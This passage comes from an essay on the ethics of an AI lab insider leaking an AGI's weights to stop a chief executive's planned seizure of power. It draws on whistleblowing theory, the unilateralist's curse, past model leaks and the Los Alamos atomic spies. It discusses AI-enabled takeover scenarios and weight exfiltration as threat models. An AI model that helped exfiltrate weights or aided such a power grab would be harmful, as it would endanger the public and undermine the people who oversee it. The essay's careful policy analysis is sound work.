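- they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong;
- they have strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

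The danger in the researcher's case comes from the chief executive's plan rather than from a fault in the AGI. It still counts under the version of the whistleblowing criteria in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility*, which covers serious harm from a firm's policies as well as its products. She has gone to her manager and the board, so she is permitted to tell the public what she knows. She has a duty to tell them if the messages she has read would convince an impartial observer and she has strong evidence that publicity would stop the chief executive.

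If she had instead skipped the board because its members would have warned him, the wording Lee quotes would make no exception. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, paraphrases a later version that asks employees to use internal procedures only as far as is reasonable and safe, which seems a sensible change.

However, De George permits employees to publish information about a product, and in this case the weights are the product. An engineer who learns that her company's cars catch fire in collisions may publish the crash tests, but this doesn't entitle her to give away the cars. De George also doesn't ask whether the disclosure itself might kill people, presumably because publishing product information rarely does. Anyone extending his conditions to an AGI's weights would have to add that question.

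The researcher also couldn't easily meet De George's conditions for a duty to disclose. She would need strong evidence that publishing the weights would prevent the takeover, which would be hard to find because the company would still have most of the computers. De George says that meeting his first three conditions is enough to make a disclosure permissible, but he doesn't claim that every permissible disclosure must meet them. Failing them therefore doesn't prove that the leak is wrong, but she will need a different argument to justify it.

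### Her share of the responsibility

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the standard theory fits real whistleblowers badly. His test case in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis, 1996) is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned that cold weather could make the space shuttle Challenger's seals fail. Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission on the disaster after the explosion had killed all seven people aboard, so it is hard to justify his testimony by the harm it prevented.

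Davis instead bases the duty to speak on complicity. Jing (2024) explains in *Speaking Truth to Power* that, on this view, helping with a wrong is itself wrong, whatever the consequences. In Kenyon's paraphrase, an employee must blow the whistle if she knows about the wrong through her involvement in the organisation, belongs to it voluntarily and believes that it is acting morally wrongly. The duty applies only if she also believes that her involvement contributes to the problem and that the problem will probably continue unless she reports it. Her beliefs about the wrong and her part in it must be justified and true.

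The researcher meets all of these conditions by assumption, so she has a strong duty to speak under Davis's theory. Davis's conditions are easier to meet than De George's conditions for a duty, because she doesn't need strong evidence that speaking will work. But the duty is to "publicly reveal what she knows", in Davis's words as CIO Wiki quotes them. She knows about the chief executive's plan and can reveal it without publishing the weights.

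Publishing the weights would also make her complicit in other people's wrongs. If a stranger used the AGI to cause an epidemic, she would have supplied the expertise. She couldn't excuse herself by saying that the stranger chose freely, because the chief executive also chooses freely and she counts her help to him as complicity. She might say that the leak would prevent more harm than it caused, which could be true, but Davis's theory was supposed to work without an argument about consequences.

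Someone who helped create a danger plausibly has a stronger duty than a bystander to help remove it. That is a reason for her to risk her career by testifying, but not to risk the lives of strangers. In Kenyon's view, the duty also depends on how much the whistleblower stands to suffer, which usually depends on her status. A famous scientist with savings would then have a stronger duty to speak out than a junior colleague who would lose her visa along with her job.

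### Leaking a state secret

If a government held the AGI, the researcher would be disclosing a state secret. Delmas calls such disclosures "political vigilantism", by which she means crossing the boundaries around state secrets in order to challenge how the state allocates or uses power. In a democracy this is normally wrong, because citizens have decided together who should have that power. Delmas thinks it may still be justified under three conditions:

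- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a programme or policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The whistleblower has tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless she has reason to think they would be useless.
- She takes serious precautions to minimise the harm, which include choosing the recipients carefully and editing the material.

Delmas doesn't treat these as a strict formula. She defends Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency in 2013, even though he didn't try to go up the chain of command. Four earlier whistleblowers at the agency had used lawful channels, and the government harassed them and prosecuted one. Official overseers may not help much if they also work in secret. Bellaby (2017) warns in *The ethics of whistleblowing* that this only adds another layer of people whom nobody observes.

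So the researcher could justify revealing the plan, but publishing the weights would break the condition about minimising harm. Snowden gave his documents to journalists, who edited them before publication. An editor can remove an agent's name and leave the story intact, but the researcher couldn't remove every dangerous ability and still have an AGI. She also couldn't choose who received it.

She might reply that Delmas is forgiving about this condition. Chelsea Manning, an American army analyst, leaked diplomatic cables that identified people who had spoken to diplomats in confidence. Delmas thinks this failure counts against the leak but doesn't necessarily make it unjustified, because the public debate gained so much. But people learned from the cables what their governments had been doing. They would learn almost nothing about the chief executive's plan from an AGI's weights, and leaking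 the weights could endanger far more people.

Delmas distinguishes whistleblowers from traitors, who try to weaken the institutions a state needs to protect itself. Someone who leaked a government's AGI would be hard to classify, because she would mean to challenge how the government used its power but would do it by giving hostile states a system the country's defence might depend on. If the government had become a tyranny, she would no longer owe it this kind of respect. She would still have to minimise harm, because that condition also protects people who have nothing to do with the government.

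Boot (2018) takes a stricter view in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*. He argues that leaking a state secret is always wrong in some respect, because it breaks a promise, violates the duties of a job and disregards how a democracy has allocated power. He assumes that good reasons can sometimes outweigh these wrongs, but he denies that anyone has a right to leak, partly because people who misused such a right could do so much damage. That reason is much stronger for an AGI. So even if this researcher's leak were justified, other employees wouldn't gain a general right to leak whenever they sincerely thought it necessary.

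### Promises and property

The researcher promised to keep the company's secrets, and the company has legal control of the weights. Neither fact would count for much if she were right about the plan, because a man who is planning to seize a country can't fairly complain that an employee broke her promise to hide his plan. Delmas and Boot agree that a promise can't oblige anyone to take part in a grave wrong. Boot adds that a promise of secrecy is usually innocent, since it doesn't in itself commit anyone to doing something terrible, but he is assuming nearly just conditions.

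Delmas also cites the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who argues that when a job's formal rules conflict with the moral responsibilities behind the job, the responsibilities should normally come first. If the researcher works on safety, her responsibility is to protect people from the company's systems. This gives her a reason to break the rules and expose the plan, but also a reason to keep the weights away from people who would misuse them.

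Property rights give way in an emergency too, but only as far as the emergency requires. If a child has swallowed poison and the pharmacy is closed, a passer-by may break the window to get the antidote and pay for the glass later, and the pharmacist has little cause to complain. But the passer-by may not leave the door open all night for anyone to take the rest of the stock, and the neighbours could rightly object if he did.

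The remaining objection to the leak comes from people in the neighbours' position. They made no agreement with the company, and its chief executive's crimes don't cancel what the researcher owes them. Saunders demands overwhelming evidence of net benefit before anyone imposes a significant risk on others, and that demand would apply to the researcher as well as to the company.

### Revealing a wrong and releasing a capability

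Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistle-blower as someone who passes on, without authorisation, information about serious wrongdoing in her organisation in order to stop it. *A justification of whistleblowing* argues that such disclosures must have a proper intention and be informative, truthful and backed by evidence. The researcher's messages could pass this test, but the weights are neither true nor false and contain no evidence of what the chief executive intends.

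Leaked weights would prove more convincingly than a memo that the AGI exists, because anyone with enough chips could run it. That may be the best argument for treating the leak as a kind of whistleblowing. But independent testers could also confirm that the AGI exists by examining it under supervision and reporting to the public, without taking a copy.

The line between information and capability isn't perfectly sharp. A whistleblower who reveals that a chemical plant leaves its poisons unguarded also tells thieves where to go. Releasing a capability can also be right. Suppose a drug company has accidentally spread a disease and is keeping the vaccine recipe secret so it can charge more. An employee who published the recipe would save many lives, and almost nobody could use it to hurt people. Leaking an AGI's weights would be riskier, because an AGI could design diseases as well as vaccines.

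Revealing the plan also leaves other people more choice than publishing the weights does. If the researcher reveals the plan, voters, judges and soldiers can decide what to do about it, and if they learn that she misled them, they can drop the matter. If she publishes the weights, no majority can later decide to keep them from terrorists. Delmas compares whistleblowing to civil disobedience because both are appeals to fellow citizens to correct an injustice. Someone who publishes an AGI's weights makes the decision for her fellow citizens instead of appealing to them.

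The usual defences of whistleblowing don't apply to leaking the weights. A better defence would compare the leak to arming people against an attacker. That can be right, but only if the weapons would protect them and nothing less dangerous would.

### Whether a narrower act would be enough

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) treats whistleblowing to the public as the kind that raises the most ethical questions, but even that is a much smaller step than publishing an AGI. The researcher could tell a state attorney general, members of Congress from both parties, allied governments or a newspaper. The chief executive may control his board and have the president on his side, but he is unlikely to control all of these people before he takes power.

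Telling them would also be a fitting response to the dangers Davidson describes. His plotters rely on a bluff that somebody could contradict, and secret loyalties work only while they stay secret. The researcher can expose either without giving anyone an AGI.

Suppose, as before, that the plan has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, and that telling Congress and the newspapers would remove half of that risk while adding 1 percentage point of new risk. The total risk would then be 46 percent. Publishing the weights would leave a 63 percent risk even if nobody misused them, so it would be the worse choice. But if telling people would remove only a tenth of the risk, the total would be 82 percent, and publication would be better as long as it added less than 19 points of new risk.

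Her case for leaking therefore depends heavily on how badly the narrower act would work. If there is time, she can find out by trying it, whereas she can't publish the weights first and then change her mind. But there may not be time, because she might lose access to the system as soon as she spoke, and the chief executive might speed up his plan.

The period in which only a leak would help is probably short, though. While courts and soldiers can still stop him, people mainly need to know what he is doing. Once he can overrule every government, he can probably also disable the computers other people would need to run the weights. A leak is most useful between these two stages, when people can no longer stop him just by knowing about the plan but could if they had an AGI.

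Even then, she wouldn't need to give the AGI to everyone to restore a balance of power. Only someone with a great many chips could counter the developer. Thousands of people with rented machines would hardly change the balance, and one of them might want to use the AGI to start an epidemic.

An employee who wanted a balance of power would have more reason to give copies to several governments than to publish the weights, much as some physicists passed on atomic secrets in the 1940s. This would still be a very dangerous leak, because she alone would choose which governments got the AGI, and they might use it against their own citizens. Publishing the weights would be better only if telling people had failed or had no real chance, she could find no group of governments that was safer than the whole world, and strangers would do less harm with the AGI than the chief executive would.

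## Whether an insider could know enough to leak

The last section's case for a leak assumed the researcher was right about everything. A real employee would know only some of the facts. She might be wrong about the chief executive, about the system, or about what a leak would do, and many other people would be in a position to make the same mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of many people can take an action alone, people take such actions too often, because the person who most overrates the action decides. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced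 rabbits before then, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Everyone in the model wants what is best for all. The action has a true value that nobody knows, and each person's estimate of it is the true value plus a random error. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, she acts only when her error is large enough to make it look good, which happens with probability *p*. If *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

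Suppose that leaking an AGI's weights would do more harm than good, and that each insider who could leak them has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite and acting on it. With 20 such insiders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. With 100, it is over 99 percent. This can happen even if none of them is careless or selfish. If leaking would do more good than harm, having more insiders makes it more likely that someone will do the right thing.

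These figures assume that the insiders' errors are independent and that anyone who favours a leak carries it out. Colleagues read the same memos and talk to one another, so they often make the same mistakes. If they all shared the same error, the chance of a harmful leak would stay at 5 percent however many insiders there were. Most people are also afraid of prison. If only one in ten of those who favoured a leak acted, the chance would be about 10 percent with 20 insiders and 39 percent with 100, which is still high for something nobody can undo.

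### How she could allow for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who want to act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest several ways to do this.

The simplest option is to share information with the other people who could act. This would be hard for the researcher, because she may not know who they are, and asking around could warn the chief executive. People also often still disagree when they are well informed.

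She could instead discount her own estimate. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their estimates. Similarly, the researcher should ask what a leak is probably worth given that she is the only person who favours it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an action is as likely to be good as bad and people's errors are typically about as large as its true value. If only one person could act, she should do so whenever her estimate is positive, but if four people could, each should wait until her estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

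An example shows how much disagreement matters. Suppose the researcher starts out thinking that a leak is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that people in her position favour a justified leak 60 percent of the time and a harmful one 5 percent of the time. If she favours the leak, she should be 92 percent confident that it is right. If she then learns that three equally well-informed colleagues have independently decided against it, her confidence should fall to 47 percent. She can make this adjustment only if she knows what they think. Colleagues who have said nothing may not have seen the messages, or they may agree with her and be afraid to say so.

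She could also keep her opinion but let others decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". She might follow existing laws and institutions, ask for a majority vote among the people able to act, or, if a vote is impossible, guess how it would go. They point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because it leaves only one decision-maker. Letting the board decide has the same advantage, even if the board is no wiser than the staff. This doesn't help much if the chief executive controls the board, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that the institutions she defers to will sometimes be biased.

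An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) adds that people can build institutions that make these situations rarer. A laboratory could prevent any one person from releasing the weights alone and give its staff an independent body to report concerns to.

An employee who takes her evidence to Congress also acts alone, so the unilateralist's curse still applies, but a mistaken report does less damage because Congress can drop it.

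### Whether dissenters have usually been right

The main objection to the principle of conformity is that much progress came from people whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

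Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to go ahead. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, that may be because people were otherwise too obedient and the curse partly made up for their obedience.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, counters that people are still too obedient. Dissenters risk prison, lawsuits and their careers, and most people are loyal to their friends, so the essay argues that a further principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress. A commenter adds that the model assumes everyone is judging the common good, whereas many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. Similarly, colleagues who own shares in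 the company may not be judging the common good, so their disagreement should lower the researcher's confidence less than disagreement from people with nothing to lose.

Even this essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. It says that people already understand the dangers, and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. There has been at least one exception. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Our researcher might give much the same reason.

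Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks society often copes with it already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are there to catch the dangers. Markets even benefit from overoptimistic entrepreneurs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Nobody would test a leaked AGI before strangers used it, so the researcher can't rely on someone else to catch her mistake.

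### Building an AGI is also a decision for everyone

The researcher could reply that her company never asked the rest of the world either. Suppose five laboratories could each build an AGI, that building one now would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 67 percent. Real laboratories also want money and fear being overtaken, which raises the chance further. A vote among the five wouldn't fix this, because people who thought AGI too dangerous may have chosen not to learn how to build it, and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention this kind of bias, and also suggest that everyone affected by a decision may deserve a vote.

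So the model does count against a company that builds an AGI on its own judgement, and against one that uses its AGI to take power because it is unusually confident that it would rule well.

The unilateralist's curse does not apply to a laboratory that merely keeps the weights of the only AGI. No other laboratory can publish them, so there is no group in which the most optimistic member gets its way. The laboratory's leaders may still be selfish or mistaken, and they may have no right to decide for everyone, but those are separate objections. If several laboratories had an AGI, any one of them could publish its weights, and the curse would lead to too much publication.

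If every member of a group has a veto, the curse can also lead to too little publication, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. An international body that controlled an AGI would therefore do better to require a large majority, as MacAskill's plan does, than unanimity.

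The company's fault doesn't excuse the researcher, because a leak would expose people to a second danger, again without asking them. The argument is a better reason for her to help outsiders stop the project than to leak the weights.

### What she has to get right

The researcher's case for leaking depends on at least four judgements:

- **The system is an AGI.** If it isn't, the chief executive probably can't use it to put himself beyond anyone's control.
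- **The holder will abuse it.** The messages she has read may be boasts, or the replies that would explain them may be missing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, first kept quiet about the possibility of an atomic bomb, then told colleagues when war broke out because he feared that Germany was building one. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.
- **Nobody else will act.** Regulators don't usually announce that they are investigating, and another employee may already have gone to them in secret.
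- **Publishing the weights will help.** The developer would still have most of the computers, and strangers might do more harm with the AGI than he would.

If she is 80 percent sure of each of the four, and they are independent, the chance that she is right about all of them is 41 percent. In the earlier example, which assumed she was right, publication could add 27 percentage points of risk before it did more harm than good. That limit now falls to about 11 points, though this is rough because a system that wasn't an AGI would also be less dangerous to publish. The 80 percent figures are also her own estimates, and in the model she is the person most likely to have overestimated them.

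### Whether the system is an AGI

This may be hard for an insider to judge, even though she can try the system herself and might expect it to be the easiest of the four. In September 2026, experts who had published results to examine disagreed about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI, had given Astra a set of small puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the software ARC Prize uses for every company's models, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With that second software, it scored 96.7 percent even at the setting with no extra reasoning.

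According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score. ARC Prize, which designed the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI, and one of its founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence to call Astra one. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so its definition is about learning, whereas the one used here is about performance.

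OpenAI had a reasonable argument for the more generous set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that ARC Prize's software discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's previous model after every move. When OpenAI kept that reasoning, as it does in ChatGPT, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage without this help. Both positions are defensible, and a person can't choose between them by studying the scores alone.

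Even a score of 99.9 percent would not have proved that Astra was an AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. Other results were mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced, then revised its index. OpenAI changed five of the figures on its launch page after publishing it.

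An employee in a secret project might have much better evidence than the public had about Astra, but no outside body would be there to dispute her company's reading of it, so she could wrongly conclude that the company had built AGI. She could also fail to recognize a real AGI, since a poor set-up might hide what it can do.

### What happened when weaker models got out

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because people might use it for spam and false news. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, then spent about 200 hours making a copy on computers that Google let him use for free. He was never an OpenAI insider, but he faced a similar choice about whether to release a model. Shevlane reports in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on interviews, that Leahy thought OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed. In June Leahy announced that he would publish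 his copy on 1 July unless someone changed his mind.

OpenAI's staff talked to Leahy for about an hour but did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers needed to learn to respect one another's caution before somebody built something dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private.

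This was close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post about the episode, praises him for it. But a commenter calls his decision purely symbolic, because his copy was weaker than even the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published. The researcher also couldn't announce a leak a month ahead and invite objections, because her company would stop her.

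Leahy's restraint made little difference to who got such a model. In August two graduate students at Brown University published a better copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted other people to be able to build on it. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". An insider at the first laboratory with an AGI would have more influence than Leahy did, because outsiders couldn't soon make their own copy. The weights would stay private for at least some months if neither she nor any of her colleagues leaked them.

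The next two cases were actual leaks. In early 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers and government organisations, and someone posted it on the internet forum 4chan. Meta said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). That July Meta published the weights of a stronger successor, Llama 2, and let most businesses use it too.

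In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a capable model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old Mistral model. The following month Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, and kept its weights private. So one developer became more open after a leak and Mistral kept its best model closed, though both may have had commercial reasons unrelated to the leaks. Both had also given outsiders copies of the models that leaked, so more people could leak them.

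No known catastrophe followed any of these releases, but this is very weak evidence that leaking an AGI would be safe, because none of the models could have caused a catastrophe. An AGI would be far more capable than they were. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. The releases are equally weak evidence about the benefits of a leak, since none of the developers had the kind of power that the researcher hopes to break.

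### Insiders who serve someone else

The model of the curse includes only people who want the best for everyone, but some insiders may want something else. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at the company. The charge is unproven, and the complaint doesn't say what he might have wanted the recordings for, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken any weights. The Indian Express reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. It also reports that in January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential information about the company's AI on behalf of China.

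If people came to accept leaks of an AGI by sincere employees, a spy could give the same explanation as a sincere employee, and it would be hard to tell them apart. A government that wanted the weights could also trick a sincere employee into leaking them, by forging messages in which the chief executive plots to seize power and making sure that a worried researcher found them. An investigator or a newspaper could check whether the messages were genuine before anyone acted on them, but if the researcher published the weights, the government would have them even if she discovered the forgery the next day.

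## The physicists who passed on atomic secrets to end a monopoly

In late 1944 Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, began giving the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory where he worked and where the United States was designing the first atomic bombs. He later said he had feared what might happen if only the Americans had the bomb. His case is the closest historical parallel to the researcher's. Other scientists shared his fear but asked their governments to give up the monopoly, so we can compare his choice with the lawful ones.

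### Bohr and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr fled German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Manhattan Project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how he met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating control of atomic energy, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He wanted a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he didn't work out who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing weapons and factories. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

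Bohr tried again in 1950 with an open letter to the United Nations. In a passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he complained that secrecy had prevented public discussion of the project and made the statesmen's task harder. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, later explained what Bohr meant by an open world. johnw's *Bohr sees a second chance* quotes his explanation that people would keep their privacy, but everything that might threaten the world's security "would have to be open to the world". Soviet laboratories would therefore have been as open as American ones. By leaking, Hall opened only the American side, and he asked for nothing in return.

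Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, also worked through official channels. Their secret *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually known as the Franck Report, warned that the bomb could not remain an American secret for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. It also warned that an arms race was certain without international control. The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before deciding whether to use it on Japan.

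They were too late, because an official committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning ten days earlier. Arms Control Wonk (2011) notes that the report did not persuade Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer. It also quotes the scientists' second-best plan. Although they were critics of a monopoly, they wrote that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start as long as possible to increase its lead.

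### Why international control failed

In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer produced the most detailed American plan for shared control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The group thought inspections alone would not work, because a country could hide a weapons programme inside a civilian one. It proposed that a new United Nations agency own all the uranium and other material that could fuel a bomb, and run every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the agency. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country gained too much if the arrangement collapsed, much as MacAskill would now spread an AGI's data centres.

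Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. No country could veto punishment for breaking the rules, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans would hand over their bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union proposed instead that every country first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and that the Security Council veto remain. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance of passing the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

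Each side had good reason to reject the order of steps the other proposed. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how far its research had progressed or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue negotiating. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets for them to bomb.

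Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. On the American side, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had convinced President Truman that the monopoly would last for many years. Secrecy rules made it hard for scientists who knew better to say so.

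Spying also damaged the case for control. When news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, public support for cooperation fell, and some scientists grew more cautious as rumours of a congressional investigation spread. Nobody had yet exposed Hall or his fellow spy Klaus Fuchs, so they did not cause that scare, but it shows how a secret leak can make an open agreement harder to reach. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of espionage changed American policy.

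Albert Einstein did not want the United States to keep the secret of the atomic bomb. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he opposed giving it to the Soviet Union or the United Nations and proposed entrusting it to a world government, though none existed.

### What Hall and Fuchs did, and why

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and went straight into the bomb project. In the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, he says that he worried about an American monopoly "if there should be a postwar depression". The Independent's *Obituary* explains that he feared a depression might bring to power a fascist government in the United States that might use the bomb to dominate the world. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and was doing most of the fighting against Hitler.

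Hall said he had planned only a brief meeting, to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed. But he brought documents to his first contact in New York, and more followed over the next few months. They included valuable information about the design of one of the two types of bomb. Fuchs had been spying since 1942, so the Soviet Union already knew that the project existed, and Hall was taking a great risk to tell it nothing new if that was really all he meant to reveal.

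The American authorities identified Hall in 1950 from a decoded Soviet telegram, but they had no other evidence and didn't want to reveal that they could read the code. They never charged him. In a statement published in 1997, he described himself at 19 as "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself". He said he could easily have been wrong about what was necessary, and that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state. He still thought his younger self had been right in essence, and he was "by no means ashamed of him".

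Hall's defence is unusually candid, but he gave it more than fifty years later. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that it was easier to talk about a balance of power in 1997 than in 1944, and suspects that Hall's ego played a large part. Hall had also moved in communist circles at Harvard, so he may have wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb for its own sake. A colleague could not have told from his later explanation alone which motive came first.

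Fuchs is a weaker parallel. He was a German communist who had opposed the Nazis as a student, fled to Britain and joined its atomic research. EBSCO's *Klaus Fuchs* says he believed his information would help the Soviet Union fight Germany. He was already spying in 1942, when there was no atomic monopoly to break, and he continued after Germany's defeat, later passing on information about the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein attributes his spying to ideology "all the way".

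Fuchs told his interrogator in January 1950 that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying, and called this "controlled schizophrenia". According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he said his conscience had driven him to confess, although the British authorities had already confronted him with what they knew. He received the maximum sentence of 14 years.

### How much time the Soviet programme gained

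The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Most estimates suggest that it would have got there fairly soon without the spies:

- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved it between one and two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
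- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

These estimates agree quite well, but they aren't independent measurements, and both Dean and Flerov had reputations to protect. Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to calculate, because Soviet scientists distrusted the stolen information and repeated all the work themselves. Most of the effort also went into producing the material for the bomb, which spies couldn't supply.

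The Americans also gave away useful information openly. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published an official account of the project. Groves supported publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limit of what scientists could say in public. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Groves cut a detail about the reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

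The monopoly that Hall wanted to end lasted just over four years. If the spies shortened it by one to two years, they cut its length by between a fifth and a third. History Today calls a saving of up to two years insignificant, but it compares that saving with a confrontation that lasted for decades.

### Whether the leak prevented a war

The journalist Dave Lindorff makes the strongest claims for the spies. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) describes his argument that Hall and Fuchs helped create mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. CovertAction Magazine's *Ted Hall Deserves a Nobel Peace Prize* (2023) says their information deterred aggressive American war plans. Both publications are openly partisan, but the fear of an American attack had some basis. Several American generals favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and a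 listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for a nuclear attack before the Soviets had the bomb.

Still, the United States had a monopoly for four years and did not attack. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons. Americans were tired of war, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, the air force didn't know where to find the Soviet atomic plants, and the United States had few bombs. A January 1946 plan called for 196, but at the end of that year there were about seven.

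Lindorff's claim therefore depends mostly on what would have happened in 1950 and 1951, when the Soviet Union might still have had no bomb if nobody had helped it. By then the United States had several hundred atomic weapons, so an attack would have been easier than in 1946. It was also fighting in Korea from June 1950, and might have been more willing to use them there if the Soviet Union had none.

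But if the Soviets had not had the bomb by 1950, there might have been no war in Korea. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South that spring. According to a Soviet record of his talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, he said the new Soviet bomb made the Americans less inclined to intervene. He gave other reasons too, including the communist victory in China, so he might have approved the invasion anyway. If the bomb did change his decision, the spies contributed to a war that killed more than two million people.

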